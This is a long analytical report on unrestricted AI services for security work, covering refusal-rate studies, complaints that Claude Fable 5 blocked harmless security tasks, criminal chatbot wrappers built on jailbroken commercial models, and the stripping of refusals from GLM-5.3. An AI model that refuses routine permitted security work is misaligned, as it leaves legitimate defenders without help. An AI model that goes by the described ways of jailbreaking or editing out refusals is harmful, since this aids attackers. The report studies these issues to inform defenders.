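The Scale AI team then removed the mention of authorisation from refused requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that mentioning authorisation provoked some refusals, perhaps because people attempting jailbreaks often claim to have permission. However, a model may answer the same request differently the second time, so asking again could account for some of the drop.

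Other studies haven't settled the matter. Zabihi and Pelaseyed added a sentence telling the models they were in an isolated environment for an authorised test. The ordinary DeepSeek model's successes on the web attacks rose from 17 to 24, but GLM's fell from 23 to 21, and both changes could be due to chance. David and Gervais tried several authorisation statements on Gemma, which still failed all 50 attempts with each one. Gemma hadn't been refusing beforehand, so this test couldn't show whether such statements reduce refusals.

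*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 penetration-test runs with four models. Every run included a statement of authorisation. If a model refused at the start, the software repeated the statement once, and no refusals remained after that. No runs omitted the statement for comparison, so the result can't show how much the statement helped. An earlier draft reported that Claude refused 42% of the time, but the researchers withdrew that figure after finding that they had mistaken errors from an overloaded service for refusals.

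A model can't verify a user's statement that they have permission, because an impostor can type the same words. Jones and colleagues describe a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to test a login page. The agent refused because it couldn't confirm that Wikipedia had agreed. Jones and colleagues propose that agents inspect a target before deciding. An inspection could show that a website is a harmless dummy, but not whether the owner of a real one has agreed to a test.

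Linder and colleagues would therefore give the stated purpose much less weight. Their framework weighs the technical risk of a request against its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users need such help. A common defensive request could get an answer even if the user didn't mention permission.

### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and security professionals began complaining almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher on IBM's X-Force security team, said in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) that the model rejected anything remotely related to security, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Security researcher Katie Moussouris said that Fable 5 refused a plain request to review code for security problems (quoted in Willison, 2026).

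Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that even asking for secure code could trigger the filters. But cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026) reports that he thought it reasonable to start with strict limits and loosen them later. Anthropic acknowledged that many users considered the safeguards too broad.

Some of the blocks were mistakes and others were company policy. Anthropic intended to block penetration testing and exploit development until it had better ways to limit them to trusted customers. It also blocked a large share of lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools could already find. A tester who was refused an exploit was blocked under the policy, while the block on Palmiotti's blog post was probably a mistake.

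The safeguards then became stricter. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It returned on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Antipov's *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* (2026) reported on July 4 that programmers were still complaining about blocks on harmless requests.

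*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, after rewriting the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. This suggests that a laboratory can remove many unnecessary blocks without abandoning its safeguards. The 85% doesn't include security requests, though Anthropic had promised to refine the security filter too.

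The complaints show that Fable 5 blocked some harmless work, but not how often, because people rarely post about the requests a model answers. Wright thinks Abliteration was trying to attract developers annoyed by these blocks. Their annoyance is evidence of demand for such a service, but not evidence that defenders need one.

### What a refusal costs

A refusal can leave a defender without one answer, delay them while they get help elsewhere, or mean that the work never gets done. Researchers have mostly measured the first of these effects. In their refusal rates, a request that the user reworded in ten seconds counts the same as one whose refusal ended an investigation.

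None of these studies timed the delays. Some were probably short. The penetration-test software needed only one automatic reminder, and Fable 5 passed blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so users still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Hugging Face's staff switched to an open-weight model when hosted models blocked them in July, and still finished their analysis within hours.

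Refusals matter more when nobody is there to reword the request. Suppose an automated investigation makes ten requests, each with the same independent chance of refusal, and stops at the first refusal. With the 0.93% refusal rate from PentestEval, about 9% of investigations would stop before finishing. With the competition's 12.2% rate, about 73% would.

Work that never gets done is the hardest effect of refusals to measure, because a defender who expects a refusal may not ask at all, which leaves no refusal to count. The Scale AI team planned to compare each student team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have shown whether refusals hurt the defence, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* doesn't report the result. Studies that compared the tasks finished by ordinary and less restricted models come closest to measuring this effect, and they found no consistent gain from removing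 refusals.

### What a refused defender can do instead

The hospital's engineer may not need a language model to check the repair. Conventional security scanners test for many known flaws and don't refuse requests. Anthropic points out that every scanner now detects Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in 2021. A scanner is less useful in the first hours after a flaw is announced, when its maker may not have added a test yet. Taking apart unfamiliar malware with conventional tools requires skills that a small hospital may lack.

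Verified access suits a firm that expects to need help with offensive security work and can apply in advance. It works poorly in an emergency, and independent researchers can't get the offensive tiers.

An ordinary open-weight model is often the closest substitute for an unrestricted service. A security team can run one itself if it can afford the hardware. Zabihi and Pelaseyed used eight data-centre processors for the DeepSeek model and four for GLM. Teams that can't afford the hardware could use a company that hosts unaltered open-weight models.

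The option of using unaltered open-weight models weakens the case for paying Abliteration. The company sells altered open-weight models, whose ordinary versions seldom refused in the tests of complete security tasks. Refusals hinder exploit work most on the leading hosted models, but Abliteration doesn't sell versions of those with the refusals removed. An independent researcher blocked by GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore get nearly the same help from the unaltered GLM-5.3 as from Abliteration.

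The altered version could still be worth paying for in work these tests left out, such as writing phishing messages for an authorised staff exercise. None of the studies compared a paid unrestricted service with an ordinary hosted open-weight model on the same defenders' tasks. Abliteration could make that comparison. With permission from some of its security customers, it could run their requests through both its product and the original GLM-5.3, then have independent testers judge how much of the work each model completed.

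## Whether the research label separates these services from criminal ones

Some sellers first advertised unrestricted models to criminals and later said the products were for security research. Others have made both pitches at the same time to different audiences. Any seller can use the research label, so buyers need to judge what kind of seller they are dealing with by features that are harder to fake.

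### WormGPT

In June 2023 a user of a hacking forum began selling WormGPT, a chatbot that he said "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". A month later, after the press had noticed it, the operators of its Telegram channel wrote, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" A black hat is a criminal hacker. The operators blamed the media for their reputation and invited researchers to test the product, according to Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about computer crime.

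Krebs on Security traced the forum account to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, who agreed to an interview. He said WormGPT had about 200 customers, including a few researchers, and that people could use it to set up firewalls and analyse networks. He also said it now blocked several subjects, including ransomware and financial crime. But in late July, someone using the same account was still telling a potential buyer that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

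By then somebody had deleted the original forum advertisement, and a new one promised privacy and a chatbot "Without Limits". A security researcher who saw only the new advertisement and the list of blocked subjects would have had little reason to think the service was meant for criminals.

WormGPT closed on August 8, 2023, the day Krebs on Security published the interview. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) says that over a hundred outlets covered the service and that its creator shut it down because of the exposure. Sophos, a security company, also reports that the developers cited media attention. The publicity was probably harder for Morais to ignore than it would have been for an anonymous seller, because he could be found and named.

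Other sellers soon took over the name. CyberScoop reported that researchers at Cato Networks, another security company, found two later "WormGPT" services running on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and Grok, a hosted model from xAI. After the Grok version revealed which model it used, its seller added instructions to keep this from customers, according to TechRadar's *Watch out AI fans*. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) says that the modern versions share no code with the original. Customers therefore cannot tell from the name who runs a service or how it works.

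### The Malla study

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these products. The title is shorthand for malicious applications of language models. The study covered 212 of these applications, but only 14 were commercial services. The other 198 were chatbots that users had set up on Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where people can build a chatbot on an existing model. Most of what the study counted wasn't for sale on the criminal market, though people sometimes cite it to support claims that this market is large.

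To find the commercial services, the researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. They searched with 145 keywords, filtered the results with GPT-4 and checked them by hand. This left 25 listings from 11 sellers.

The researchers found the other 198 chatbots by searching Poe and FlowGPT and testing ones that looked suspicious. They kept only those that produced usable malicious code, phishing emails or phishing websites, so the 198 can't show how often such chatbots work.

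The products whose models the team could identify used eight models: four from OpenAI, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and two altered open-weight models with few or no restrictions. The team read the product's code or hosting page where possible, and for three services it trained a program to recognise which model had written an answer. Most of the products used an existing model with added instructions and no further training.

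The researchers obtained working access to nine of the 14 services and tested them on requests for malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. About two-thirds of EscapeGPT's answers to the code requests compiled, meaning a computer could turn them into a program that runs, while only 5% of XXXGPT's did. Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse at both code and phishing emails than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

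The nine services produced 50 programs meant to exploit two known flaws. Of these programs, 22 compiled and none worked. In a separate survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails that people had written before GPT-3.5 existed. Participants could not see the senders' addresses, which often give away real phishing emails.

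These results describe the models of 2023, which were much weaker than those of 2026, so they are poor evidence of how well today's services work. The finding that sellers mostly repackaged other people's models has held up better.

### Sellers who claim to have their own model

Xanthorox was first announced in October 2024, and its developer says it is for ethical hacking, penetration testing and security research. He publishes documentation and video tutorials and answers email. But he also advertised Xanthorox on darknet forums in February 2025, and he sells a version that turns a customer's description of malware into a finished program.

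Xanthorox's developer claimed that it used its own models on its own servers. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested this claim for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They found that the chatbot's standing instructions included a jailbreak, which would be pointless if the developer had built a model without refusals. The chatbot's answers suggested that it ran on Google's Gemini. Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in violation of the company's rules.

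Xanthorox wrote clear, effective code for the two attack-related programs that Sancho and colleagues requested. However, it couldn't search the internet and had no information about fairly recent software flaws, so a penetration tester who needed help with a newly announced flaw would have had to supply the details. Sancho and colleagues concluded that it fell short of its advertising.

Kriminal's sellers made a similar claim in 2026, telling users of a cybercrime network that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (programming interface). ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published that August, found that it used Grok. The code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor listed Grok as the main engine for all chats, and the chatbot also named Grok when the researchers asked what it was.

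A seller can program a chatbot to give any answer, so the website's code is better evidence of which models Kriminal uses. The code may have been partly out of date, because it listed versions of Grok 3 while the chatbot said it was Grok 4. It also listed Claude for long documents, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that nothing else confirmed this. It is unknown how Kriminal's operators got access to Claude, if they did.

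Luciferus may be a different kind of product. On August 24, 2026, Sophos found it advertised on a hacking forum as a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos couldn't verify this claim and thought, with low confidence, that the service used Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. In one test of the cheapest plan, Sophos asked Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. Luciferus provided source code, but Sophos didn't run it, so the test didn't show whether the malware worked.

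Luciferus and Abliteration are technically similar if Sophos is right about Qwen, since each hosts an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. Most criminal sellers seem instead to offer wrappers around jailbroken commercial models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market that had consolidated around such access by the end of 2025. However, a seller can use either design to serve researchers or criminals.

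### Penetration testing for a criminal audience

Research and criminal products can also look alike. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Cato Networks' findings about a Russian-speaking seller known as Trim. By June 2026, Trim was advertising AI Pentest Checker, which combined jailbroken Claude models with an open-weight model and 14 conventional scanning tools. Trim promised that it would scan a website and produce a PDF report in under ten minutes.

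Clients expect a report from a penetration test, and Cracken and Alias Robotics sell products that do comparable work. A buyer who saw only Trim's list of features could easily mistake it for one of these products. The main differences were that Trim advertised on a criminal forum, using an account that had earlier explained there how to bypass Claude's safeguards, and that the product depended on access Anthropic hadn't agreed to.

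KawaiiGPT, a free tool that appeared in July 2025, is described on its website as a companion for "Cyber Pentesting". When Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested it later that year, the tool wrote a fraudulent bank email, basic programs for moving through a network and stealing email, and a ransom note. An authorised red team might ask for all of these in a realistic exercise, and Abliteration advertises help with the first two. So the output alone doesn't show whether KawaiiGPT's makers are sincere about penetration testing.

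Unit 42 also tested a service it calls WormGPT 4, which its sellers had been advertising on Telegram and underground forums since September 2025. The service produced a ransom note and a program to encrypt a victim's files. Its website described it as AI "without boundaries", and its developers wouldn't say which model they used.

Other sellers don't use a research label. According to Sophos' *AI in the underground*, the maker of Apex AI offered it on a forum in April 2026 for "carding, hacking, and malware creation". Carding is fraud with stolen payment cards. Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, describes another service whose sellers marketed it directly to criminals.

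But an advertisement on a criminal forum can also make a legitimate tool look criminal. Sophos also found a post there about Metatron, a free penetration-testing assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The poster wanted to show other members how to misuse legitimate tools. Metatron's developers aren't responsible for that post, so it would be unfair to class their tool as criminal because of it.

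### Comparing the two markets

The table compares the openly marketed services with those sold on criminal markets, using features that an outsider can at least partly check. Services vary within each market, so many entries apply only to the service they name.

| Feature | Openly marketed services | Criminal-market services |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Named companies | Usually only a forum name; reporters identified WormGPT's maker |
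| Payment | Subscriptions, prepaid packs or contracts; accepted methods mostly unknown | Cryptocurrency at WormGPT, Xanthorox and Kriminal |
| Stated exclusions | Abliteration: text describing child sexual abuse; self-harm | WormGPT: ransomware, financial crime and others; Xanthorox: phishing sites |
| Identity checks | Abliteration: none as standard; Pingu Unchained: for deeper access; Cracken Red: contract required | None at Kriminal's checkout or when SOCRadar bought a WormGPT service |
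| Logging | Abliteration: prompts not stored by default; Pingu Unchained: every exchange logged | Xanthorox: developer says he stores nothing; others mostly unknown |
| Where advertised | Company websites, programming forums | Hacking forums and Telegram, often with an ordinary website too |
| What is advertised | Malware analysis, exploits and phishing exercises for authorised work | Malware, phishing and fraud; sometimes penetration testing |

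A seller's advertising is the best way to tell research services from criminal ones. A seller who offers help with illegal work on a hacking forum has chosen criminals as customers, whatever they later claim on a website. Checking this takes some research because sellers can delete their posts, as happened with WormGPT. An ordinary website is weak evidence that a service is legitimate, since Kriminal has one that appears in Google's search results, with a login page and a list of prices.

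An advertisement's audience is a more reliable sign than its wording of whether a service is meant for criminals. ThreatDown says that the descriptions of four built-in assistants in Kriminal's code reveal criminal intent. But one description, "exploit research · reverse engineering · offensive code", would fit on Abliteration's page for security teams. Another mentions tracing assets and money flows, which fraud investigators also do. Kriminal's name and its promotion on a cybercrime network are much stronger evidence of its intended users.

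Having a named company behind the service is also a meaningful difference, because customers can sue the company, reporters can question it, and police can serve it with a court order. Morais's case shows that a named person can still run a criminal service, but it also suggests why most sellers stay anonymous. Since a seller can invent a company name as easily as a research purpose, a buyer should check that the company is registered and that real people are responsible for it.

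Payment methods are weaker evidence. Xanthorox accepts only cryptocurrency, which Sancho and colleagues think hints at the users its sellers want. Some honest customers also like to pay privately, so accepting cryptocurrency among other methods isn't suspicious in itself. Accepting only cryptocurrency makes it harder for police to trace customers and for customers to get their money back.

Stated exclusions don't separate research services from criminal ones. Morais said that WormGPT blocked ransomware, while neither of Abliteration's stated exclusions covers computer crime. Judged by these lists alone, WormGPT would look like the more responsible service. Abliteration's terms require permission for any target, but Xanthorox's terms also forbid illegal activity. Such rules matter only if the seller enforces them, and whether it does is often unknown. Sancho and colleagues didn't try to make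 phishing sites with Xanthorox because its developer threatened to close the accounts of customers who did.

Identity checks and logging distinguish some openly marketed services from criminal ones, but not Abliteration. SOCRadar paid in cryptocurrency for a service using the WormGPT name and got access within an hour, without any vetting. Abliteration doesn't routinely check identities either, and it doesn't store prompts by default. Pingu's logs and Cracken's contracts distinguish those services more clearly from criminal ones.

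Some criminal sellers also screen customers, but to keep out security researchers rather than criminals. When Lin and colleagues tried to buy access to a service called DarkBERT, they asked about its abilities and performance. The seller suspected that they were white hats and refused to sell. A legitimate company would expect such questions from a careful customer, so asking them is an easy way to help distinguish legitimate sellers from criminal ones, though a confident fraudster could still answer them.

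Unit 42 writes that the developer's intent and the absence of ethical guardrails are often all that separates a harmless research tool from a dangerous one. The absence of guardrails can't distinguish research services from criminal ones, because openly marketed services advertise it too. That leaves intent, and the best evidence of it is whom the seller tried to attract and what the seller does after learning of misuse. Even good evidence of a seller's intent doesn't reveal much about the customers, because thieves and curious researchers can both buy from either an honest company or Kriminal.

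### What a legitimate buyer risks

A security firm that chooses the wrong seller can harm itself and its clients, even if all of its own work is lawful. The firm may pay for access and never receive it. This happened to Lin and colleagues when they bought WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically. Other buyers complained of the same thing on forums. Rapid7 says many of the smaller services are scams or short-lived rebrands. A buyer who has sent cryptocurrency to an anonymous seller is unlikely to get a refund.

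Even if the service works, the customer may not get the model they paid for. Xanthorox customers paid $300 a month for what they thought was privacy on the developer's own servers, but at least some of their requests went to Google. Asking the chatbot which model it uses is unreliable, especially now that sellers know to hide the answer. Lin and colleagues' method of comparing a service's answers with those of known models is better, but few small firms could carry it out.

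Because of false claims about the model, testers also cannot promise clients that their data will stay private. Suppose a penetration tester pastes a client's network settings into Kriminal and asks for help finding a weakness. The text could pass through Kriminal's servers to xAI, to a web-search provider, and to OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other models. The client has not agreed to this, and the tester may have broken a confidentiality agreement without knowing that these companies were involved.

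Customers' details are also at risk. In February 2026, someone posted what they said was the customer database of a website using the WormGPT name, with more than 19,000 users' records, including email addresses and payment data. The operators hadn't confirmed the leak, but the sample looked like real user records, according to Zimmermann in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say*. A researcher who had signed up to study the service would be listed with its criminal customers and might have to explain this to an employer or the police.

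Openly marketed services can also leak data, and Pingu's detailed logs would be a valuable target. But a named company usually has legal duties to protect personal data and a reputation to lose, while an anonymous seller can abandon the service and start again under another name.

Access can also disappear without warning. On January 4, 2024, OpenAI retired two outdated models, and three of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had tested stopped working. OpenAI may not have had those services in mind. By March, only four of the nine were still available.

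A wrapper also works only while its supplier fails to notice the violation or doesn't act on it. Google could cut off Xanthorox once it had confirmed the violation. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (August 2026) reported that Kriminal breaks xAI's rules against jailbreaking Grok and reselling its output. It also reported that neither company had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved.

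ThreatDown considers Kriminal hard to shut down because it uses many suppliers, each of which sees only part of the operation. But some suppliers matter more than others. If xAI closed the accounts Kriminal uses, the service would lose its main model, and its operators would have to find another way to access Grok or move customers to a different model. The website might stay online but give noticeably worse answers, and customers might never learn why.

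Abliteration avoids this risk by hosting open-weight models itself, and Luciferus may do the same. Customers still depend on the seller staying in business and on the companies that supply its computers. A firm that needs guaranteed access during an emergency would be safer with a model on its own hardware, where it can also verify which model it is running.

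## How much the services add to what an attacker can already do

A criminal who uses Abliteration might have done just as well without it. Added capability is what a service lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow. Suppose a thief has a 30% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with Abliteration's help and a 28% chance with a free model. The service adds two percentage points, no matter how much of the work its model does. If the thief can't run the free model and would have a 5% chance alone, the service adds 25 points.

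Those percentages are invented. A real estimate has to combine tests of the models the services host, information about what else different attackers could use, and records of actual attacks.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

Outsiders have tested GLM-5.3, the model behind Abliteration's best-known product, several times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview only with selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

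*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results from two tests. In ExploitBench, models tried to build complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the other test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released only two months before announcing GLM-5.3, succeeded in none.

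One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a copy of a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human help. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

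An expert can do much more in twenty minutes than a beginner can, because the expert knows which target to choose and can tell when the model has gone wrong. These sessions are therefore better evidence of how much time a skilled attacker could save than of what a novice could do. Either attacker would still have to get the exploit to a victim, avoid detection and turn the access into money.

Attacks with several stages are harder for the model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes a test by Irregular, an AI security research firm, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a problem both for a security firm that has promised to stay within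 an agreed target and for an attacker who needs to go unnoticed.

### Why the scores differ so much

GLM-5.3 has scored 12%, 54% and 61% on ExploitBench, depending on who ran the test.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | US model compared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) |
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |

Anthropic counted only complete exploits and reported the success rate per attempt. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. A partly finished exploit can help a defender judge how serious a flaw is, and a skilled attacker might be able to finish it. A novice can do little with a partly finished exploit, so Anthropic's 12% is the better guide to what a novice would get from one attempt.

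The result also depends on which model GLM-5.3 is compared with. Anthropic used a model it had announced five months earlier, which helps explain why the two nearly tied. According to Vonk, CAISI found GLM-5.3 clearly weaker than the best US models and about four months behind them. In CAISI's results on another test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best US model scored 44.4%.

Both testers had switched off the safeguards on the US models. A criminal with an ordinary account gets the safeguarded versions, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced offensive requests in OpenAI's own test. A weaker model that carries out such requests can therefore be more useful to that criminal.

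Z.ai also announced a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym gives a model a description of a known flaw, and the model has to produce an input that triggers it, usually by crashing the program. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that this doesn't measure whether a model can find a flaw, although eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* calls CyberGym a test of detecting vulnerabilities. Crashing a program is also much easier than taking control of it, and a crash may not reveal anything new. In one set of results that noze describes, 759 crashes led to nine confirmed new flaws.

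The 84.5% score also belongs to Z.ai's original model. Z.ai announced it on August 14, 2026, before publishing the parameters, so Abliteration could not yet have altered them. A company that advertises an altered GLM-5.3 with this score is assuming that its changes did not damage the model.

ExploitGym tests something closer to what an attacker needs, because the model must turn a flaw into a working exploit. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks with a six-hour limit. However, noze found in the notes to Z.ai's release that the testers adjusted the limit for the number of tokens each model produces per second, so it isn't six hours of clock time. An attacker racing to exploit a newly announced flaw could wait longer than six hours for the same work, or less, depending on the speed of the service he uses.

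### Whether removing refusals weakens a model

Fasano and colleagues also tried three techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated world, running each one 50 times. The model went along with the attack in 64%, 92% and 100% of the runs. The technique that reached 100% was editing the refusals out of a copy of the model. None of the techniques worked on Claude, partly because two of them require a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers.

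The edited copy still refused between 2% and 12% of a separate set of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% before the edit. Its performance on science questions didn't fall.

This fits Zabihi and Pelaseyed's finding that abliterated models did about as well as ordinary ones on most security tasks. Some altered models perform measurably worse, depending on the model and the quality of the editing. The effect of Abliteration's editing on its version of GLM-5.3 is unknown.

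A criminal might accept an altered model that has lost some skill if it always complies. If an ordinary model complies 64% of the time, the altered one gives him more successful attacks per attempt as long as it keeps more than 64% of the original's skill. But he can often retry after a refusal. If each try has the same independent chance of compliance, the ordinary model will comply at least once in three tries about 95% of the time. The altered model then has to keep nearly all of the original's skill to be worth using, unless repeated tries would get him banned from the ordinary one.

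Developers have not found a reliable way to stop people from removing refusals. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 in several ways, including training it to reject malicious tasks, screening risky requests, and monitoring the model's work. These measures do little once someone else hosts a copy with its refusals removed. Z.ai delayed the release of the model's parameters to do safety work, then published them on August 25. Abliteration launched its version six days later.

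Some researchers hope to build models that would lose their useful abilities if their refusals were removed. Simple attacks have defeated several defences against retraining, and by the summer of 2026 no developer of open-weight models had publicly demonstrated a convincing solution. Until one does, a new open-weight model's abilities are a reasonable guide to what an unrestricted service could sell within weeks.

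### What else an attacker could use

There are thousands of uncensored models to choose from. Lin and colleagues couldn't test all of the roughly 700,000 models on Hugging Face, so they mapped which ones people had built from others and which training data they had used. A program started with 1,218 models known to be uncensored and used these connections to identify 11,598. The researchers then tested a random sample of 84 of them and found that all were uncensored, so the program's true error rate is probably below 4%.

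Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each. A third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms, so deleting them from Hugging Face would leave many copies available. WBUR, a public radio station in Boston, reports that removing a model's refusals no longer takes much time or expertise, so the supply has probably grown since that study.

But these counts don't show how many of the models could help with a serious attack. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' study, has seven billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3. A small model may be all a fraudster needs to write a fluent email in a foreign language, so Abliteration adds very little for that job. But an attacker who wants a browser exploit needs a strong model, however many weak ones are available.

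An attacker may be able to use a strong, unaltered model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the original GLM-5.2 helped with exploit development and that people who ran it themselves could get around its safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that members of hacking forums had found very basic jailbreaks sufficient. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests of cyber tasks.

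An attacker who can jailbreak GLM-5.3 on an ordinary hosting service already gets much of what Abliteration sells. Abliteration spares him repeated jailbreak attempts, which matters most in long automated jobs, where one refusal can stop the work. It also doesn't store his prompts by default, according to *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, whereas an ordinary host might keep them and close his account.

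Stolen accounts and wrappers can give criminals access to stronger closed models, but the laboratories' filters still apply and the access can end at any time. The lead of closed models over open-weight models is also shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

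Those months are valuable to defenders who have verified access to the stronger models. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. When that period ends, more attackers can start using the best open-weight model if a service hosts it without refusals. Some will look for flaws that defenders have found and repaired, but on computers whose owners haven't yet installed the fixes.

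### What hosting adds

GLM-5.3 is far too large for an ordinary computer. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, gives its predecessor's size as 744 billion parameters, and Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model. A compressed copy might use four bits, or half a byte, for each parameter:

744 billion × 0.5 bytes = 372 gigabytes

A common type of data-centre processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model's 372 gigabytes of parameters alone would fill most of the memory of five processors. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and more if it serves several people at once. At eight bits per parameter, which usually preserves the model's quality better, it would need ten processors. Kimi K3 would need 18 even at four bits. A model with seven billion parameters takes up only 3.5 gigabytes at four bits and can run on many laptops.

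People can rent these processors. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour each, five would cost $10 an hour, or $7,200 for a month of continuous use. A criminal who needed the model for six hours would pay $60, which would buy 12 million tokens at the $5 per million that Abliteration charged for a large model in July 2026.

Hosting therefore saves money for someone who uses the model occasionally, but $60 wouldn't stop many criminals. The larger benefit is that hosting takes less skill and time. An Abliteration customer only has to create an account and pay, while someone who rents processors has to find an altered copy that works, load hundreds of gigabytes of data and get several processors to run one model together.

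A criminal gang with an experienced engineer probably saves only a few hours by using Abliteration. A novice gains more, unless he could already jailbreak the original GLM-5.3 on an ordinary host. Once he has access, his lack of skill becomes the main limit. Attempts to write a browser exploit succeed only 12% of the time, and he may not recognise the one that worked.

The service could make the most difference to someone with intermediate skills, such as a capable programmer who has never run a large model and wants to exploit a flaw before its victims fix it. Saving a few hours would matter to him, and he knows enough to use the output.

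### What attackers have done

Criminals were using AI in attacks before Abliteration launched its GLM-5.3 product. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations over the previous six months in which attackers used Claude, an ordinary hosted model with safeguards. The attackers included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and people with political motives.

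Anthropic looks at how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of each operation. A gang that sends an old type of malware to a thousand companies instead of a hundred has gained scale, even if it can't break into anything it couldn't before. Tests such as ExploitBench mostly measure depth, so they can miss gains in scale.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers as gaining mainly speed and scale from AI agents. CyberScoop reported that the agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using these agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Their methods weren't new, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. On December 5, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned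 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

It is unknown whether anyone has carried out an attack with an openly marketed service. An attacker using a cheap open model could be an Abliteration customer, but could equally be running the model himself or using an ordinary host. The rise since September followed both Abliteration's launch in August and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 to everyone, so the timing can't separate the effect of the service from that of the model.

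Axios reported in June that the AI-written exploits seen in real attacks were often poor. GLM-5.3, released two months later, is better at writing exploits, but poor exploits may not limit criminals much. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any one task, and that private AI agents could change that economy by helping with many tasks at once.

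Arithmetic supports part of his argument. If writing malware takes up a fifth of a gang's working time and a model makes that work five times faster, the gang's total working time falls by only 16%. If the model speeds up every task by the same amount, including choosing victims, moving through their networks and negotiating ransoms, the total falls by 80%. But some criminal work, such as moving stolen money, depends on people and banks, and a language model may not speed it up much.

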